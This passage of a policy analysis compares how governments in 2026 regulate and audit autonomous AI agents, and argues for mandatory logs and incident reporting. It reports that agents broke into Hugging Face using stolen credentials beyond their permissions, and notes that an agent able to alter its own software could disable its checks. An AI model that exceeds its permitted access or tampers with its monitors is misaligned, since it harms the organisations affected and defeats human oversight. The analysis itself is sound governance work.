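| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
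| Illinois SB 315 | 2028 for audits | Frontier developers | Annual independent audit | Binding | No, the audit is annual |
| White House accord | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Six signatories | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Voluntary, no penalty | The company monitors its own models |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | 16 October 2026 | Nobody | Real-time monitors, protected logs, shutdown | Voluntary, no penalty | Recommended for the operator |

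### Investigations and lawsuits

Existing law can also be used against a company after its agents have caused harm. The FTC is investigating AI developers, and California has sued OpenAI. Such investigations and lawsuits cannot stop an agent's action as it happens, but they can force a company to produce records that it would not show an evaluator it works with voluntarily.

The FTC's main power is to enforce a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It could treat a company's broken public safety promise as deceptive, which might eventually give the White House accord some legal force. The agency usually cannot fine a company for first violating the ban, but it can seek an order, and then penalties if the company breaks the order. In privacy and data security cases, such orders have often lasted 20 years and required an outside assessment every two years. A similar order against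 an AI developer could create a long-term auditor whom the company could not dismiss at will, but the assessments would be much too infrequent to detect an agent's misconduct as it happened.

Private lawsuits matter more for companies that merely use agents. The California law AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the invoice company did business there and its agent paid the wrong account, it could not defend itself against the supplier by saying that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that it took reasonable care, but to support that it would need a record of the rule it set, the check that ran and what Ortiz saw before approving the payment.

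## Why do rules trail deployment, and is waiting a mistake?

People who say that rules for AI agents are not expected before 2027 may mean official guidance, a legal duty to keep logs, or a legal duty to audit agents as they run. Several governments have already published guidance. The EU's logging duty has a start date but covers only some uses, and no government has set a date for a general duty to audit agents in real time.

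### Three meanings of "not before 2027"

| What the claim could mean | What has a date | What has no firm date |
|---|---|---|
| Final official guidance on agents | Singapore, January 2026; five countries' security agencies, April 2026; China, May 2026; NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | NIST's overlay of security controls for agents |
| A binding duty to keep agent logs | EU high-risk uses such as hiring, December 2027; AI in regulated products, August 2028 | Most other uses, including paying invoices |
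| A binding duty of real-time auditing | Nothing | All general-purpose agents |

The claim is wrong about guidance. The date in Nair's article applies only to NIST's unfinished overlay. Forkast, which published the article, went further and stated that no major jurisdiction had issued guidance on autonomous agents by mid-2026, but Singapore, China and the five-country group had all done so. The claim holds only if "final" means that nobody will revise the text, and guidance on agents is unlikely to meet that standard soon.

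The claim is correct for logs, and even a little optimistic, because the EU's logging requirement starts in December 2027 and exempts many systems already on sale. For real-time auditing, the claim wrongly implies that a rule is coming. Trading is a partial exception, because the EU's monitoring rules for trading programs would presumably cover an AI agent that decides which orders to send, although the firm would still be monitoring itself.

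### Singapore, China and the UK

Singapore moved first. IMDA, the government agency responsible for the digital and media industries, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

The framework covers much of what real-time auditing needs. IMDA advises organisations to prioritise monitoring of high-risk activities, such as database updates and financial transactions. The invoice agent could lose 4,800 euros through those two actions. An organisation should also decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but for a serious one the organisation may have to halt the agent until a person has looked at it. Nobody should be able to delete the records of an agent's failures. IMDA also suggests tracking how often human reviewers overrule the agent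 and how quickly they respond, which could reveal that an employee approves every payment within two seconds.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is not binding. The law firm CMS describes it as a "best-practice guide" in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The framework recommends audits at regular intervals, not in real time.

One of IMDA's case studies shows that deployment can get ahead of record-keeping even in a cautious organisation. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gave its staff two coding agents in October 2025 and began setting up central logging and monitoring during this first phase of deployment. In the meantime, it kept the agents away from critical systems and blocked their connections to outside tool servers, so a mistake could do only limited damage.

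China's main text on agents is a set of Implementation Opinions that three government bodies issued on 8 May 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, developers should distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses are permitted and apply registration, testing and product recalls under existing law. For office work and other lower-risk uses, the Opinions rely mainly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The invoice agent would probably fall into this lower tier, unless a regulator treated its payments as finance.

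The Opinions call only for officials to "explore" blockchain and similar technology to make agents' behaviour traceable in key uses. The items on security and governance set no start date or penalty for companies. The 2027 date in Chinese policy is a target for deployment. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) cites the government's goal of raising adoption of agents and similar applications above 70% by that year.

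China can impose binding rules on companies quickly. In April 2026 the same regulator issued rules on AI services that imitate people for sustained emotional interaction, and they took effect on 15 July. ByteDance and Alibaba responded by switching off the custom agents in their consumer apps, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Those rules exclude workplace assistants, so they wouldn't cover an agent that pays invoices.

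The Chinese text closest to real-time auditing is an industry pact on agents, published on 4 November by 20 organisations, including a state research institute, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that it provides for monitoring agents as they run and cutting them off automatically when they behave abnormally. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) shows that the pact is a form of self-regulation. A law may follow, since the State Council's 2026 work plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to PolicyCN.

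The UK has relied on its existing regulators. In a 2023 white paper, the government gave them five general principles to apply to AI, including safety and accountability, and decided not to put those principles into law at first. British agencies also joined the voluntary five-country guidance on agents in April 2026. An invoice company in Manchester may have to keep records under accounting or data protection law, but neither the white paper nor the guidance requires it to keep its agent's trace.

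### What regulators in every country lack

A law on agents has to define what an agent is, and Singapore's IMDA acknowledges that "there is no consensus" on this. Its description requires some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps, and treats memory as optional. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that China's guidelines define an agent as a system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. An invoice agent that retains nothing between tasks would clearly be an agent under Singapore's description, but its vendor could argue that it isn't one under China's.

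A very broad definition, by contrast, could cover an ordinary payroll program. The EU avoided the question by regulating uses, but its rules leave out most of the work that agents do. Lawmakers could instead regulate actions, for example by requiring a record of any payment for which software chose the recipient.

Regulators also have no accepted way to test whether a monitor works. *Agentic AI Evaluation*, the page of a research programme Brookings runs with two universities, argues that accountability, liability and oversight all depend on reliable measurement. IMDA says agents need new kinds of tests, partly because their long runs are hard for people or simple programs to grade.

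In a trial that Google ran with Singapore's government, one agent helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need. The testers had logged its reasoning at each step, which partly explained the errors. The agent sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it received. But the trial did not establish how many such errors would be acceptable.

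Setting a pass mark for monitors would be even harder. If a law required a false alarm rate below 10%, Zhang and colleagues' monitor would pass on one of their datasets and fail on another. Partnership on AI has listed 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones for policymakers and researchers, and suggests monitoring, sandboxes and testbeds as a first step.

The shortage of auditors limits what any law could achieve. METR struggles to hire enough researchers to assess a few developers, while the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) reports that 82% of executives plan to adopt agents within one to three years. If a law made each of their companies hire an outside auditor, most would have to wait or settle for someone unqualified. China's Opinions treat auditing as an industry to build up, and call for more third-party testing services whose results different bodies would recognise.

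Finally, governments depend on companies for much of what they know about agents. IMDA's case studies come largely from organisations that build or use agents, and Chinese technology companies helped launch the pact meant to restrain them. In the US, NIST's centre for AI standards asked for outside comments on securing agents to inform its future guidance, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Consulting companies makes sense because they know the systems best, but officials who see only the examples companies offer cannot tell how often agents fail. Regulators know too little to write rules partly because incident reports, which would supply some of this evidence, are not mandatory.

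Delay is also a political choice. Geopolitechs summarises China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026) describes Singapore as setting guardrails while leaving space for innovation. Even if everyone agreed on a definition, neither government would necessarily impose a logging duty immediately.

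### Sixteen months of progress

The EU postponed its logging duty for uses such as hiring by 16 months. A common way to measure agents' progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an agent completes half the time. If that length doubles every four months, it grows over the delay by a factor of:

2^(16/4) = 2⁴ = 16

If agents could handle tasks of up to one hour on the original date, they would handle tasks of up to 16 hours by the new one. At that rate, the 19 months between the 2010 flash crash and the SEC's market access rule taking full effect would amount to almost five doublings. IMDA revised its guidance in about four months, or one doubling.

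The four-month figure is uncertain. METR, which produces the best-known estimates of time horizons, warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the strongest models are still following the trend. If the doubling time were seven months, METR's earlier long-run estimate, horizons would grow by a factor of about five instead of 16. Time horizons also measure success at tasks, not harm, so a horizon 16 times as long does not make an agent 16 times as dangerous.

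Fast progress can support arguments for or against waiting. A rule that prescribes a particular monitoring method could be out of date before it takes effect, but one that requires a record of each tool call would work equally well for a one-hour task and a 16-hour one.

### The case for waiting

The UK government argued in its 2023 white paper that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to technical change. When EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, they argued more narrowly that the standards companies were supposed to follow did not exist yet.

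This concern is reasonable. For example, if a 2025 law had required monitoring of agents' written reasoning, companies would now be paying to comply with a rule that was becoming less useful, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less than that of earlier models.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also find that methods for managing agents vary greatly in maturity. Some are well established, while those for groups of agents and for agents built from several companies' parts are still being researched. This is a good reason not to write detailed rules for groups of agents yet, but a much weaker reason to delay rules on access limits or logs for a single agent.

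Another objection is that regulation favours large firms, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, who invests in start-ups, warned that big AI companies would use regulation to protect themselves from start-ups and open-source developers. His investments give him an interest in the matter, but outside audits do favour large firms, because hiring an auditor takes a far larger share of a small vendor's revenue than of OpenAI's. The cost of a tamper-evident log is mostly in setting it up, since publishing its hashes can be very cheap. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as California did from its heaviest duties.

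Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that governments should rely on existing law and the courts before they add rules for AI. Forkast lists US rules on banking, health records, employment and consumer protection that already apply to companies that use agents. Just Security also points to existing international law, but as a foundation for governing agents rather than a reason to wait.

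Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a claimant still needs evidence. If the invoice agent pays the wrong account, the supplier has to rely largely on the invoice company's records to show what went wrong. A company that kept no log may be in a better position than one whose log shows that it ignored a warning. A logging duty would therefore complement liability law and make it work better.

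Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider the fear of uncontrollable agents overstated, because it assumes agents with unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that in practice people can impose spending limits, access controls and shutdowns. Those controls work in many cases. For example, an invoice agent with a limit of 5,000 euros cannot pay out 50,000 in one transfer. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials to go beyond their initial permissions.

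### The case for acting

Bengio and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and more accountability for developers. Their report sets research priorities and does not propose a law, but its diagnosis fits the events of 2026. OpenAI already had an auto-review check but did not apply it to the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, and more research would not have corrected that failure.

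In the opinion article *Governing AI that actually listens*, Juraj Mavračić, founding director of Symbiotic Dynamics, argues that companies already have the technology to enforce rules while an agent runs. He gives the example of a medical device deciding at 2 a.m. whether to inject insulin. Rules inside the device could block a risky dose, alert a doctor and record the decision before a central reviewer could respond.

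Mavračić is right that software can check an action against clear rules in time, as the published delays for permission checks show. However, the article contains no test results, and his proposal that agents carry their rules and enforce them internally is risky, because an agent that can alter its own software could also alter the check. The rules should run in a separate program that the agent cannot reach.

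A critic quoted by PYMNTS complained that generative AI had emerged and spread while NIST deliberated, and that NIST's response to agents was "more RFIs [requests for information], more listening sessions, more convening". The complaint about speed is less fair now that NIST has helped write the detailed October practices, but companies are still free to ignore them.

The best argument for acting early on logs is that no later law can recover an agent's actions if nobody recorded them. Choosing the wrong fields for an audit record would waste some of companies' money, but lawmakers could change the list a year later. Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would be a first step because it would set standards for logs, though most companies could still ignore them.

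Incident reporting also requires no new science. A regulator has to define an incident, provide a form and set a deadline, as California and New York have done for the largest developers. The definition will be imperfect at first, and some companies will report too much or too little, but officials would still learn from the reports which failures are common before they decide what monitors must detect.

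Critics of voluntary oversight also point out that a company can narrow or withdraw the access it has promised or granted. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, former OpenAI researchers, see OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators as an example. Voluntary access still produces useful findings, and a badly designed legal duty could lead companies to offer only the access the law requires, instead of the deeper access that METR has at Anthropic.

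Depending on a company's goodwill can put pressure on an evaluator even if the company never withdraws its cooperation. METR considered whether the findings in its Hugging Face report might keep it from being invited back. An auditor with a legal right to enter would not have to consider that.
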